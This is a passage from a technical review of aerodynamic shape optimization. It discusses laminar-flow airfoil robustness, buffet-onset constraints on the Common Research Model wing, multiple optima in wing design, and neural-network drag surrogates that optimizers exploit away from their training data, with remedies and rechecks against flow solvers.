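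Halila and colleagues tested the extreme case by recalculating their optimized airfoils with fully turbulent flow. The table gives drag in counts for airfoils developed from the NACA 0012, at Mach 0.2 and a Reynolds number of 4 million. A dash means they gave no value.

| Airfoil | Lift 0.3, with transition | Lift 0.3, fully turbulent | Lift 0.5, with transition | Lift 0.5, fully turbulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
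| NACA 0012 | 51.2 | 91.1 | 60.7 | 96.7 |
| Optimized with transition at 0.3 | 34.2 | 90.7 | – | – |
| Optimized with transition at 0.3 and 0.5 | 37.8 | 89.5 | 41.8 | 94.0 |
| Optimized fully turbulent at 0.3 | – | 88.1 | – | – |
| Optimized fully turbulent at 0.3 and 0.5 | – | 88.6 | – | 93.1 |

The multipoint design weighted its two lift coefficients equally. With transition, it had 26% less drag than the NACA 0012 at a lift coefficient of 0.3 and 31% less at 0.5. Adding the second condition raised the drag at 0.3 by 3.6 counts compared with the one-point airfoil, because transition on the upper surface moved forward from 66% of the chord to 50%. The benefit of adding the second condition is unknown at 0.5 without the one-point airfoil's drag there.

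Losing all the laminar flow more than doubles the multipoint airfoil's drag. Even then, its drag is only 0.9 counts higher than that of the airfoil optimized for turbulent flow, at either lift coefficient. By this calculation, choosing the laminar shape risks little. The larger danger is planning an aircraft's fuel and range around 38 counts of drag when the airfoil could produce 90.

The table does not show how much drag the optimizer saved by accounting for transition, because it omits the drag of the fully turbulent designs in clean air, where they would also have some laminar flow.

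Fully turbulent flow may not be the worst case either. *Uncertainty analysis and robust shape optimisation for laminar flow aerofoils* (Hollom and Qin, 2021) reports Rashad and Zingg's finding that an airfoil designed for a low threshold can perform much worse at a higher one, which represents smoother air. In smoother air, the boundary layer may still be laminar when it reaches the steep pressure rise near the tail, and it then separates. Rashad and Zingg dealt with this by optimizing over three thresholds at once.

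Hollom and Qin treated the threshold as a random quantity that is most likely to be 9 and never higher. Under their distribution, it falls below 7 about a third of the time. They chose the distribution by judgement because little data exists, and they considered values above 9 very unlikely in flight. Such values can occur in very smooth air, as in the Stuttgart tunnel, where the threshold is about 12.

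They used XFOIL and a genetic algorithm to redesign a laminar airfoil, the NLF0215, for a lift coefficient of 0.7 and a Reynolds number of 9 million. For each candidate, they computed the drag at 19 thresholds from 0 to 9, then looked for designs with a low average and a low standard deviation. The best designs cut the average drag by at least 2 counts and the standard deviation by at least 3. Their drag fell only a little at a threshold of 9 and much more at lower thresholds.

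At lift coefficients above 1.0, however, the new airfoils had more drag on average than the original, and near 1.0 their drag was especially sensitive to the threshold. Hollom and Qin had sampled many thresholds but only one lift coefficient.

Minimizing the variation can also defeat the purpose of a laminar airfoil. An airfoil whose flow was always turbulent would show no variation, because it would have no laminar flow to lose. When Hollom and Qin optimized the RAE 2822 for transonic flight, some of the designs with the least variation in efficiency were less efficient on average than the original.

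All these studies rely on calculations for their optimized airfoils. The wind-tunnel evidence is better for a transonic wing that NASA engineers designed by an inverse method, choosing pressures that suppress the waves and the crossflow. *Goal-Driven Adaptive Sampling Strategies for Machine Learning Models Predicting Fields* (2026) reports that a test of a half-span model confirmed extensive laminar flow at cruise conditions.

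## Transport wings: unmodelled buffet and false optima

Drela expected whole wings to suffer from point-tuning as airfoils do. Researchers have looked for this effect mostly on the Common Research Model, a public design for a long-range airliner about the size of a Boeing 777. Experienced aerodynamicists designed its wing to cruise at Mach 0.85, so an optimizer starts from a good design.

### Thin tips and sharp noses

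Lyu, Kenway and Martins (2015), in *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark*, optimized the wing without its fuselage. They used a RANS code and 720 shape variables at a single flight condition, Mach 0.85 with a lift coefficient of 0.5. Drag fell 8.5%, from 199.7 counts to 182.8, and the shock disappeared. The saving was about 17 counts on each of the three finest grids, so grid error explains little of it.

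The wing would still have been a poor design. The constraints preserved its internal volume but let the thickness at any point fall to a quarter of the original. The optimizer thickened the wing by up to 20% near the root, where the chord is long and extra thickness adds the most volume, and thinned it further out. The tip's thickness was only 3.3% of the chord, which would require a much heavier structure. The outer wing also had a sharp leading edge, which makes the flow likely to separate at other angles of attack. Lyu and colleagues wrote that the optimizer "exploits a weakness in the problem formulation".

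A better flow code would not have fixed either feature. When the team ruled out any loss of thickness, the optimized wing had about 5 counts more drag. In another run, they minimized the average drag at five conditions, which were cruise, 10% more lift, 10% less lift, and Mach numbers 0.01 higher and lower. The resulting wing had a blunter leading edge, a weak shock at every condition, and about 2 counts more drag at cruise. They thought that improving the leading edge further would require more conditions, such as one at low speed.

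Kenway and Martins (2016), in *Multipoint Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing*, optimized the wing for seven sets of flight conditions, using 768 shape variables. The single-point wing had 8.1% less drag at its design condition but performed poorly elsewhere. All four three-point optimizations reduced this problem, but the one with widely spaced Mach numbers produced a wing with two separate efficiency peaks, rather like Drela's two-point airfoils. The wings optimized for five and nine conditions performed similarly to each other and were the most consistent, although Li and colleagues' rule would call for hundreds of conditions.

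### Shaking that a steady code does not compute

Buffet, like drag, limits a transonic wing. As lift or Mach number increases, the shock on the upper surface strengthens until the boundary layer separates at its foot. The shock and the separated flow can then become unstable together, and the shock moves back and forth about ten times a second. The resulting shaking, called buffet, makes the aircraft uncomfortable and hard to control, and it can damage the structure. *Transonic Buffet Modeling via Invariant Manifolds* (2026) shows the onset of buffet on the OAT15A airfoil. At a fixed Mach number, the flow is steady up to a critical angle of attack and then begins to oscillate. The critical angle is lower at higher Mach numbers.

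Certification rules require an airliner in cruise to be able to produce 1.3 times its normal lift before buffet begins, which is enough for a turn banked at 40 degrees. This 30% margin also limits altitude, because thinner air requires a higher lift coefficient.

A steady RANS code does not compute the buffet oscillation. Unsteady codes can, but each calculation takes a lot of computing time, and an optimization would need hundreds of them. Even a perfect unsteady code would predict no buffet if the optimizer ran it only at cruise, because a wing in normal cruise does not buffet.

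In *Buffet-Onset Constraint Formulation for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, Kenway and Martins (2017) optimized the wing of the complete Common Research Model, with fuselage and tail, for drag at cruise alone. Drag fell from 249.5 to 240.9 counts. When they mapped the new wing's efficiency (Mach number times lift-to-drag ratio) over a wide range of conditions, the peak was outside the buffet margin, where an airliner may not cruise. Within the region where the aircraft would normally fly, the new wing was on average 4.6% less efficient than the original.

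### A limit on separated flow

Kenway and Martins looked for a quantity that a steady code can calculate and that rises as buffet approaches. They chose the area of separated flow and built a constraint from it:

1. Run the steady code at two demanding conditions. One has 1.3 times the cruise lift at Mach 0.85. The other has the lift of level flight at Mach 0.89.
2. At each point on the surface, find the angle θ between the air's velocity just above the surface and the oncoming flow. If cos θ is negative, the air is moving backwards and the flow counts as separated.
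3. Replace this yes-or-no test with a smooth function, because a gradient-based optimizer cannot use sudden jumps. Apart from a small shift in the switching point, the function is χ = 1/(1 + e^(20 cos θ)). It is close to 0 in attached flow and close to 1 in reversed flow.
4. Add up χ over the surface and divide by the aircraft's reference area S_ref, which gives S_sep = (1/S_ref) ∫ χ dS.
5. Require S_sep to be no more than 4% at both conditions, and use the adjoint method to calculate how it changes with the shape.

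Kenway and Martins chose the 4% limit by comparison with an established estimate based on the lift curve. Lift rises almost in a straight line with angle of attack until separation reduces it. An engineer shifts that line 0.1 degrees to the right and takes buffet to begin where it crosses the real curve. For the original wing, between Mach 0.8 and 0.9, a limit of 4% agreed best with this estimate. The agreement is partly a fit, since they chose the limit to produce it.

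Wind-tunnel measurements by other engineers gave a more independent check. They had recorded the strain at the root of a model of the wing, and this strain fluctuates more once buffet begins. At Mach 0.70 and 0.85, the separated area reached 4% near the angle of attack where the fluctuations grew.

The table gives the results for the full aircraft. The last column shows efficiency averaged over Mach 0.83 to 0.86 and over the 4,000 feet just below the ceiling set by each wing's buffet margin.

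| Conditions in the objective | Limit on separation | Best efficiency | Change in average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wing | – | 17.13 | – |
| Cruise | No | 17.73 | −4.6% |
| Cruise and two near buffet, equal weights | No | 17.18 | −0.5% |
| The same three, two-thirds of the weight on cruise | No | 17.31 | +1.1% |
| Cruise | Yes | 17.67 | About 0 |
| Five near cruise | No | 17.35 | +0.6% |
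| Five near cruise | Yes | 17.40 | +2.0% |
| Five near cruise, with the lift coefficient also free | Yes | 17.36 | +2.1% |

The limit added little drag. In the single-point runs it lowered the best efficiency by 0.3%, or a little under one drag count if both peaks occur at about the same condition. In the five-point runs it lowered the average efficiency by about 0.2% over the original wing's operating region. The aircraft more than recovered this loss because the limit let it cruise higher, where the wing was more efficient. An aircraft whose engines were too weak for the higher altitude would not get that benefit.

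Adding near-buffet conditions to the objective raised cruise drag much more. With equal weights, the optimized wing had 2.8 counts more drag at cruise than the original, though this run also delayed buffet the most. Different weights gave a better wing, but Kenway and Martins had picked them arbitrarily and did not expect them to suit every aircraft.

### Whether the limit can be exploited

S_sep is a proxy for buffet, so an optimizer could in principle satisfy the limit without delaying buffet. Kenway and Martins rejected the lift-curve estimate as a constraint partly for this reason. If an optimizer made the straight part of the curve less steep, the shifted line would cross the real curve later, and the predicted onset would improve with no change in separation. Some researchers still optimize this estimate directly. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable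 Shape Optimization* (2026) maximizes the lift coefficient at which the estimate predicts buffet.

The separation limit is harder to satisfy falsely, because the separated area grows quickly once the shock starts to separate the flow. The predicted onset therefore changes little if the limit is somewhat wrong. The lift-curve estimate also stayed close to the separation limit on most of the optimized wings' buffet boundaries. But both predictions came from the same steady code and would share any error in modelling separation. The tunnel data covered only the original wing, and the C-141 tests showed that such data can guarantee little about an optimized wing.

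For numerical stability, the optimizer evaluated the buffet conditions with a more dissipative version of the code, which slightly underestimated the separated area. When Kenway and Martins analyzed the single-point wing with the more accurate version, its buffet boundary was a little lower than the constraint was meant to ensure.

A more basic objection is that the size of a separated region does not determine whether the flow is stable. *Transonic Buffet Suppression by Airfoil Optimization* (2024) makes this objection and instead calculates whether a small disturbance to the steady flow would grow or decay. For the NACA 0012 at Mach 0.7, the disturbance decays at an angle of attack of 4.6 degrees and grows at 4.7, in agreement with unsteady simulations. This stability calculation is closer to the definition of buffet, but it still depends on a turbulence model. To save time, the optimizer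 also used a surrogate fitted to 150 sample airfoils, and it could exploit the surrogate's errors too.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Assisted Reduced-Order Modeling for Identifying Dominant Features of Transonic Buffet*, propose the boundary layer's displacement thickness at 80% of the chord as a better measure. In steady simulations of 500 airfoils, it distinguished flows before and after buffet onset with 98.5% accuracy, and they found it more reliable than the area of separated flow. However, they defined onset by the lift-curve method, so the 98.5% measures agreement with another estimate. They also left out flows within 0.05 degrees of onset, although an optimizer is likely to push a design right up to its buffet limit. A limit at a single position may also be easier to exploit than one on the whole surface, since a local change of shape could thin the boundary layer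 only at that position.

Large-eddy simulation could provide a more independent check of a finished wing. *Studies of Transonic Aircraft Flows and Prediction of Initial Buffet Onset* (2024) suggests that the method may be able to predict buffet onset, but notes that little data exists for full-scale aircraft.

### One wing with many optimal shapes

A wing with hundreds of variables might have many local minima. Lyu and colleagues tested this by starting from three randomly distorted versions of the wing, with wavy surfaces and sharp edges. The three searches found several minima, but these had nearly the same shape and drags within 0.1 counts of each other.

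Those searches could not alter the wing's planform, its outline seen from above. In *Multimodality in Aerodynamic Wing Design Optimization*, Bons, He and colleagues (2017) let the optimizer change it. They started from a plain rectangular wing at Mach 0.5 and used up to 143 variables to vary its chord, twist, span, sweep, vertical bending and cross-section. An earlier inviscid study by Chernukhin and Zingg had found seven local minima for a similar problem.

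Bons and colleagues first ran an Euler code with a few kinds of variable at a time. When only the chord could vary, nine of ten random starts led to the same elliptical wing, the shape that classical theory predicts, and the tenth run failed. When the wing could twist and bend up or down, 15 random starts gave five wings with an upturned tip and ten with a downturned one. The downturned group seemed to contain several optima, with the middle of the wing at different heights. When the team continued optimizing the highest and lowest of these on a grid with eight times as many cells, both turned into the same new shape, which did not lie between them. The coarse grid had produced the separate downturned optima, so only two optima remained, one with an upturned tip and one with a downturned tip.

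With all the variables free, the Euler optimizations produced much stranger wings. The limit on the bending load at the wing root was too strict for the required lift and span. The optimizer met it by making the outer wing push downwards, and drag rose by 300%. After the team removed this limit, eight searches converged to eight different wings, most of them paddle-shaped and widest at the tip.

The paddles disappeared when the team modelled friction. In four RANS searches with all the variables free, the team found three optima. Two of the wings had a bulge in the chord at mid-span, which added about 5 counts of drag. The drop from eight optima to three is weak evidence that friction reduces the number of optima, because the team ran fewer RANS searches and ran them at a higher lift coefficient.

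In one case, friction created more than one optimum. When only the chord could vary, RANS searches at low lift gave wings with wavy outlines, and three random starts led to two different outlines. Friction is highest near the leading edge, where the boundary layer is thinnest, so a long chord has less friction per unit of area. For laminar flow over a flat plate, the friction drag on each metre of span is proportional to the square root of the chord. If half of a plate with a 1-metre chord is lengthened to 1.5 metres and the other half shortened to 0.5, the area stays the same but friction drag falls by 3.4%. Either half can be the longer one, so several solutions are equally good. At higher lift, the waves disappeared because induced drag, which favors a smooth, nearly elliptical outline, matters more.

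A coarser grid had hidden the two wavy optima, but in the Euler runs it had created false ones. When the team required the chord to shrink steadily from root to tip, the waves disappeared and drag rose by only about 0.1 counts, less than the modeling error. The same requirement removed the mid-span bulge when all the variables were free, and one of the resulting wings had less drag than any found without it. A constraint cannot lower the true minimum, so the earlier searches must have stopped at local minima with higher drag.

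In the 2017 paper, Bons and colleagues concluded that several optima remain when the analysis includes friction, but that real physics can explain them. The 2019 journal version of *Multimodality in Aerodynamic Wing Design Optimization* attributes the extra optima either to "modeling inaccuracies" or to a lack of practical design constraints. This explanation fits the merged Euler shapes and the wavy outlines well, but it fits the upturned and downturned tips less well, since both remained with a finer grid, friction and the limit on chord. The downturned tip usually had slightly less drag, but a ground-clearance requirement would probably rule it out on a low-winged airliner.

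## Neural-network drag models under optimization

Optimizing a wing takes many flow solutions, and each can be slow. Fazliani and colleagues needed about 50 minutes on a graphics processor to compute the flow over one transonic wing, while a surrogate model trained on such solutions took about 0.14 seconds on an ordinary processor. Many recent surrogates are neural networks, and an optimizer that uses one can exploit the network's errors as well as those of the flow solver that generated its training data.

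### Training a network on a code's output

A neural network is a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To build a drag model, engineers run the original code on many shapes and flight conditions, then adjust the weights w to minimize the average mismatch:

L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ, w) − D_code(xᵢ))

Here f is the network's prediction, xᵢ is one of the N training cases, and ℓ is a function that grows with the mismatch. The sum covers only the training cases, so it doesn't constrain the prediction for a shape unlike any of them.

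The earlier airfoil has one design variable, x, and a true drag of 100 + 50x² counts. In this example, the training cases cover only x from −1 to −0.2, and the network fits them perfectly. Far from their data, networks of a common type extrapolate in roughly a straight line. If this one does so from x = −0.2, where the slope is −20 counts per unit, it predicts 78 counts at x = 1, where the true drag is 150 counts. An optimizer that may choose any x between −1 and 1 will choose 1, the point furthest from the data.

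Engineers usually test a network on held-back cases from the same range as the training data, which would not reveal this error. Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction*, measured how different an optimizer's shapes can be from the training data. They trained networks on RANS solutions for 28,589 airfoils, then collected another 3,409 airfoils that optimizers had produced along the way in transonic design tasks. For each airfoil, they calculated the average distance to its five nearest neighbours in the training set. Of the optimizers' airfoils, 98.1% were further away than the 95th percentile for the training airfoils, compared with 10.2% of the randomly held-back airfoils.

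Sharpe and Hansman call design optimization "an adversarial process" because the optimizer can gain from errors in the model as well as from real physics. The resemblance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network, is loose because most of the failures below involve large changes of shape.

### NeuralFoil and its confidence output

Sharpe and Hansman trained NeuralFoil to imitate XFOIL. To generate training cases, they blended three airfoils at random from a database of 2,174, altered the blend at random, and drew a random angle of attack and Reynolds number. They ran XFOIL on 7.9 million cases. It found a solution in 56% of them, and the network learned lift and drag only from these cases.

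The largest version of NeuralFoil has an average drag error of 2.0% relative to XFOIL on held-back cases, many of which involve stalled flow or delicate transition. On 189 easier cases the error is 0.37%. It analyzes 100,000 cases in 12 seconds on a laptop, compared with 42 minutes for XFOIL. It suits an optimizer better than XFOIL in one respect, because its predicted drag varies smoothly with the shape, without the small dips that trapped some of Adler and colleagues' searches.

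The cases in which XFOIL failed also had a use. Sharpe and Hansman trained NeuralFoil to estimate whether XFOIL would converge, and they made this estimate fall towards zero far from the training data:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = q − d²

The network produces the raw score q. The distance d is how far a case is from the average training case, in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between the inputs. NeuralFoil has 25 inputs, so d² averages 25 over the training data, and a typical case needs a raw score of about 27 to reach a confidence of 0.90. If d² doubles and the raw score stays the same, the confidence drops to nearly zero. An engineer can set a minimum confidence as a constraint, as with a minimum thickness.

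The confidence is high where XFOIL would probably converge, even if XFOIL converges to the wrong drag, so it does not measure accuracy directly. The distance term treats the training data as a single cloud, so a shape in a gap within the data may still count as close.

### How well the confidence limit works

Sharpe and Hansman solved Drela's six-point *Daedalus* problem with both XFOIL and NeuralFoil and got similar airfoils. The NeuralFoil optimization took about 7 seconds. Their listed constraints did not include a minimum confidence, and they concluded that NeuralFoil is not prone to exploitation.

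Fazliani and colleagues repeated the problem with five optimizers and required a confidence above 0.90 at all six lift coefficients. For the four best airfoils, the average drags from NeuralFoil and XFOIL differed by less than 0.5%. Both codes also ranked the five airfoils in the same order.

But the *Daedalus* problem is a mild test, because its six flight conditions and its constraints on thickness and pitching moment lead to a fairly ordinary airfoil. Fazliani and colleagues also set a harder problem, maximizing the lift-to-drag ratio at a single condition with a Reynolds number of 10 million. Without constraints, the optimizers produced meaningless shapes with predicted ratios of 400 to 700. The thinnest and most curved airfoils had the highest predicted ratios and the lowest confidence, so maximizing the ratio led the optimizers away from the training data.

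With the constraints in place, including a confidence above 0.90, four optimizers, each followed by gradient-based refinement, reached a predicted lift-to-drag ratio of about 360. XFOIL gave about 327 for the same airfoils. The constraints prevented the absurd results but left an error of about 9%. This may be partly because the objective is a ratio. If the network overestimates lift by 4% and underestimates drag by 4%, the ratio is about 8% too high.

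A surrogate can also mispredict a constrained quantity. NeuralFoil's pitching moment was off by 0.003 to 0.005 near the limit of −0.133, so Fazliani and colleagues tightened the limit to −0.125 for the refinement. Otherwise, the finished airfoils might have violated the original limit in XFOIL's analysis.

Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of the confidence limit alone in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*. They used NeuralFoil to optimize a small glider's wing section together with its flight path. The angle of attack and Reynolds number change during a flight, so they required a confidence of at least 0.6 near every condition on the calculated path. They then designed a glider to land in the shortest distance, with and without this limit.

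| | With the limit | Without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted landing cost (lower is better) | 192 | 160 |
| Confidence | 0.97 | Almost zero |
| Conditions near the path where XFOIL failed | – | 92% |
| Median error where XFOIL converged | 3.5% | 13% |

Without the confidence limit, the predicted result was 17% better, but the wing section was 33% thick and its upper and lower surfaces crossed. The 13% error probably understates the problem, because it covers only the few conditions that XFOIL could analyze. The limit added almost no computation, since NeuralFoil calculates confidence along with lift and drag.

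### From the network to the air

All these checks compare NeuralFoil with XFOIL. The error that matters to someone building the wing has two parts:

D_network − D_air = (D_network − D_XFOIL) + (D_XFOIL − D_air)

More training data can shrink only the first part. The second part includes all of XFOIL's own weaknesses, so an optimizer using a perfect copy of XFOIL would still favor the very thick airfoils that Adler and colleagues considered impractical. The recomputed ratio of 327 also deserves some caution because it is for a Reynolds number of 10 million, the highest at which they recommended designing for laminar flow.

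Sharpe and Hansman compared NeuralFoil with wind-tunnel measurements of the NACA 0012 over a wide range of angles of attack, and the lift and drag agreed fairly well. But the flow is stalled over much of that range, and there NeuralFoil relies on formulas that another researcher fitted to wind-tunnel data. The comparison also used a standard airfoil, so, as with the C-141, it is weak evidence about optimized shapes.

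### Optimized shapes back in the original solver

For transonic airfoils and cars, the original solver is usually a flow code that needs more computation than XFOIL. Lei and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to redesign two airfoils, the RAE 2822 and the OAT15A, for low average drag at Mach 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 with a lift coefficient of 0.8. Their network predicts the whole flow around the airfoil, and they calculate the drag from that prediction.

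In one set of runs, the optimizer used the network's predicted flow without correction. In the other, Lei and colleagues gave that flow to ADflow as a starting guess, and ADflow then made up to six corrections by Newton's method, which usually needs a good starting guess. On one difficult airfoil, Newton's method converged in 5.6 seconds from the network's flow but failed from a uniform flow.

In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization*, Seiler, Talabot and colleagues (2026) optimized car bodies and used a generative model to keep them close to realistic cars. They changed 20 cars until a surrogate model predicted 30% less drag, then simulated the new shapes in OpenFOAM, an open-source flow solver.

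*Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) describes a neural network for cars that detects when a shape is unlike its training data. For a kind of sedan unlike that data, the researchers simulated 150 variants, retrained the network on 120 of them, and then optimized the car.

The table compares the predictions for the optimized shapes with the original solvers' results.

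| Optimized shape | Safeguard | Prediction compared with the original solver |
|---|---|---|
| *Daedalus* airfoil | Confidence above 0.90 | Drag within 0.5% for four of five airfoils |
| Airfoil with the highest lift-to-drag ratio | Confidence above 0.90 | Ratio of 360 predicted, 327 recomputed |
| RAE 2822 | None | Average drag off by 11.8 counts |
| RAE 2822 | Up to six corrections by ADflow | Average drag off by 1.7 counts |
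| OAT15A | None | Average drag off by 10.0 counts |
| OAT15A | Up to six corrections by ADflow | Average drag off by 0.4 counts |
| 20 cars | Shapes kept close to realistic cars | 30% reduction predicted, 17.35% recomputed |
| Sedan | Network retrained on 120 simulations | Drag coefficient of 0.2599 predicted, 0.2541 recomputed |

An error of 10 or 12 counts is large for a transonic airfoil. Drela's one-point optimization of the RAE 2822 saved 66 counts in total, and refining an already good airfoil often saves only a few.

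Part of the shortfall for the 20 cars arises because the surrogate predicted only pressure drag, while OpenFOAM also computed friction. If friction stayed the same while pressure drag fell by 30%, friction would have to make up 42% of the original drag to explain the whole shortfall. That is much more than is usual for a car, so the surrogate was probably also wrong about the pressure drag.

For the sedan, the network instead underestimated the drag reduction. It predicted a 5.3% reduction from the original car's drag coefficient of 0.2745, while the simulation gave 7.4%. The optimizer's curse makes predictions too optimistic on average, but the prediction for a single design can still be too pessimistic.

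A surrogate can be reliable when the design has few variables. *Faster by Design* (2026) varied only the angle of a car's rear diffuser, the sloping underside that helps produce downforce. The network's drag and downforce predictions agreed closely with the flow solver over the whole range of angles. With a single variable, the researchers could check the entire design space, which is impossible with 20 variables.

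Accurate flow predictions do not guarantee accurate drag. Mehta (2026), in *DD-RNO*, trained a network to predict the flow around airfoils and first calculated drag in the usual way, by adding up the pressure over the surface. The rank correlation with the true drags was only 0.250, where 1 would mean that the network put the airfoils in exactly the right order. This version would have been a poor guide for an optimizer, which depends on that order. Replacing the ordinary sum with a learned one raised the correlation to 0.997. Even a correlation of 0.997 over a varied set of airfoils does not ensure the right order among the very similar ones at the end of a search.

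### When every optimizer ends in the same corner

Fazliani and colleagues found the worst failures on three-dimensional shapes. They optimized a car using a surrogate trained on 12,000 simulations, with 20 variables limited only by a permitted range for each. Four quite different optimizers arrived at nearly the same car, with a predicted drag coefficient of about 0.065, roughly a quarter of the sedan's. Its rear end drooped almost to the ground, and 13 of the 20 variables were at the edge of their range.

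The researchers could not recompute the optimized car's drag because the simulations came from commercial software under a restricted licence. Instead, they narrowed the variables' permitted ranges in two stages, and even more variables went to their limits. If the surrogate had had a genuine optimum inside the ranges, the optimizers might have settled there.

Something similar happened with a blended-wing aircraft, whose body and wing form a single surface. The optimizers gave it a short span, about equal to its length. Its predicted drag was 30 to 40 counts, of which only about 10 were pressure drag, compared with a total of about 270 for a reference design. In classical theory, the induced drag coefficient of a flat wing is at least C_L²/(πA), where C_L is the lift coefficient and A is the square of the span divided by the wing area. Here A was 1.02, so 10 counts would allow a lift coefficient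 of no more than 0.06.

Fazliani and colleagues then required A to be at least 2.5. The predicted drag roughly doubled but was still implausible, and the optimizers moved to a different corner of the design space. For the drooping car, the fix suggested by their diagnostic software was a constraint on rear ground clearance. That would rule out this car, but judging by the blended-wing result, the optimizers might just find another error.

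### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to keep an optimizer near the surrogate's training data is to search only realistic shapes. *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions* describes two earlier methods that do this. In the first, one network generated airfoils and another rejected the geometrically invalid ones. The second, Bézier-GAN, learned a small set of variables that describe existing airfoils, and the optimizer searched only over those variables.

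Newer work also uses generative models to choose the training data. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) compares how well surrogates predicted the lift-to-drag ratio of the shapes an optimizer passed through, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A surrogate trained on a wide range of shapes scored 0.33, and one trained on random shapes scored 0.20. A surrogate trained on shapes from a diffusion model, which generates examples by gradually removing noise, stayed reliable throughout the search. One trained on a range tuned by an expert also did much better than the one trained on the wide range. The test was fairly easy, because all the flow calculations were inviscid and the shapes stayed near the NACA 0012.

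Such a restriction may exclude good designs along with bad ones. The Stuttgart group optimized airfoils partly to find unconventional shapes, which a filter trained on existing airfoils might have rejected. The filter also tests a shape's appearance rather than its drag. Seiler and colleagues report that a competing method achieved larger drag reductions by turning cars into featureless shapes. Those shapes really would have less drag, so rejecting them added a requirement missing from the objective, that the result still be a car, rather than correcting the surrogate.

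**Penalizing uncertainty.** A confidence limit takes little extra work to add once the network has a confidence output, and both Fazliani's and Affinita's groups tested one under optimization. Sharpe and Hansman mention a softer alternative, biasing the model's predictions slightly toward worse performance wherever they are uncertain. NeuralFoil's rough formula for wave drag already tends to overestimate it, which steers optimizers away from thick airfoils with strong shocks. But either method can also steer an optimizer away from a good but unfamiliar shape.

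For networks without a confidence output, Affinita and colleagues suggest using the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately. Suppose five networks predict drag of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 counts for one airfoil and 102, 103, 104, 105 and 106 for another. The first airfoil has the lower average, 100 counts compared with 104, but adding one standard deviation to each average gives about 114 and 105, so the second ranks better. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. They may also share the same error, especially if trained on the same data. Affinita and colleagues did not test an ensemble, because NeuralFoil already supplies a confidence.

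Engineers can also run the original solver on the shape the optimizer chose, add the result to the training data, retrain the network and optimize again. If the network had underestimated that shape's drag, the optimizer becomes less likely to choose it again. The loop can stop when the network and the solver give about the same drag for the chosen shape. This removes false gains one at a time, but it never tests good shapes that the optimizer rejects because the network overestimates their drag.

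The computing time for a recheck depends on the solver. XFOIL can recheck an airfoil in about half a second. *CANTO* (2026) describes optimizing a simplified car body through a network, and each recheck used a grid of about 22 million cells and 133,333 time steps. Fazliani and colleagues report about 90 processor-hours for one simulation of their car. At that rate, the 150 simulations for the unfamiliar sedan would take 13,500 processor-hours. The researchers also chose the sedan variants for retraining beforehand instead of using designs the optimizer had produced, so the study did not test the full loop.

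Lei and colleagues' method checks and corrects the network's prediction for every candidate during the search, not only for the winner. A generation of 32 airfoils took 29 seconds with the network alone, 70 seconds with corrections, and 1,080 seconds with ADflow from scratch. In *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations*, Zafar (2026) also uses networks to supply starting guesses for a solver, but for wings and whole aircraft, and warns that average accuracy does not show that a surrogate is reliable.

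The main advantage is that the solver can measure how far a predicted flow is from satisfying its equations, even for an unfamiliar shape. When Lei and colleagues allowed 15 corrections on the optimizers' airfoils, the median drag error fell from 7.5 counts to less than 0.001. The average error was still 2.9 counts because a few cases remained badly wrong. An optimizer could favor those cases, so it should reject any candidate whose flow has not converged. Full convergence typically took 9 to 11 corrections, so six were often too few, which probably explains some of the error left in the two redesigned airfoils. Even full convergence would only reproduce ADflow's answer, including any errors in how it models turbulence and transition.

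## Finding a code's errors on purpose and checking with a better model

Rechecking a neural network with its original solver doesn't reveal the solver's own errors. To find those, engineers must compare the solver with a wind tunnel or a more complete code. Both are expensive, so engineers must choose the comparisons carefully. Cruz chose them by searching for cases where the solver was likely to be wrong. Optimizers often find an analysis code's weak spots by accident, so an engineer might use a similar search to find them on purpose.

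### Looking for the worst disagreement

What Cruz calls anti-optimization is a search for the conditions where prediction and experiment differ most. A large gap should be easier to trace to its cause than a small one, which can have many causes, such as a crude physical model, poor convergence or a programming mistake.

The test case came from NASA's plans for a robotic airplane on Mars, which would unfold in mid-air and pull out of a steep dive. The pullout uses several kilometres of altitude in the thin atmosphere, but less if the wing has a high maximum lift coefficient. The wing can reach Mach 0.8, like an airliner's, at a Reynolds number as low as 43,000, which is more typical of birds and model airplanes. Nobody had validated predictions of maximum lift under these conditions.

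Cruz made the predictions with MSES, which Drela used for the *Daedalus* airfoils, and with a second code that combines airfoil data into the lift of a whole wing. The experiment tested a plain rectangular wing in the Transonic Dynamics Tunnel at NASA's Langley Research Center. It covered speeds between Mach 0.3 and 0.8 and Reynolds numbers between 25,000 and 250,000.

Cruz first tested a spread of conditions chosen in advance by statistical experimental design. One of them, Mach 0.500 at a Reynolds number of 36,790, showed a large gap, so Cruz added more tests around it. The table lists some of the results.

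| Mach number | Reynolds number | Measured maximum lift coefficient | Predicted | Measured minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 59,140 | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.001 |
| 0.452 | 40,055 | 0.985 | 0.900 | 0.085 |
| 0.500 | 36,790 | 0.987 | 0.881 | 0.106 |
| 0.551 | 33,521 | 0.978 | 0.860 | 0.118 |
| 0.550 | 90,900 | 0.998 | 0.944 | 0.054 |
| 0.700 | 27,680 | 0.850 | 0.810 | 0.040 |
| 0.800 | 24,584 | 0.921 | 0.808 | 0.113 |

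Over most of the range, the prediction was within 0.05 of the measurement, which Cruz considered good enough for preliminary design. The worst prediction, at Mach 0.551, was 12% too low. The uncertainty in that difference was about 0.04 at 95% confidence, so measurement error alone is unlikely to explain it.

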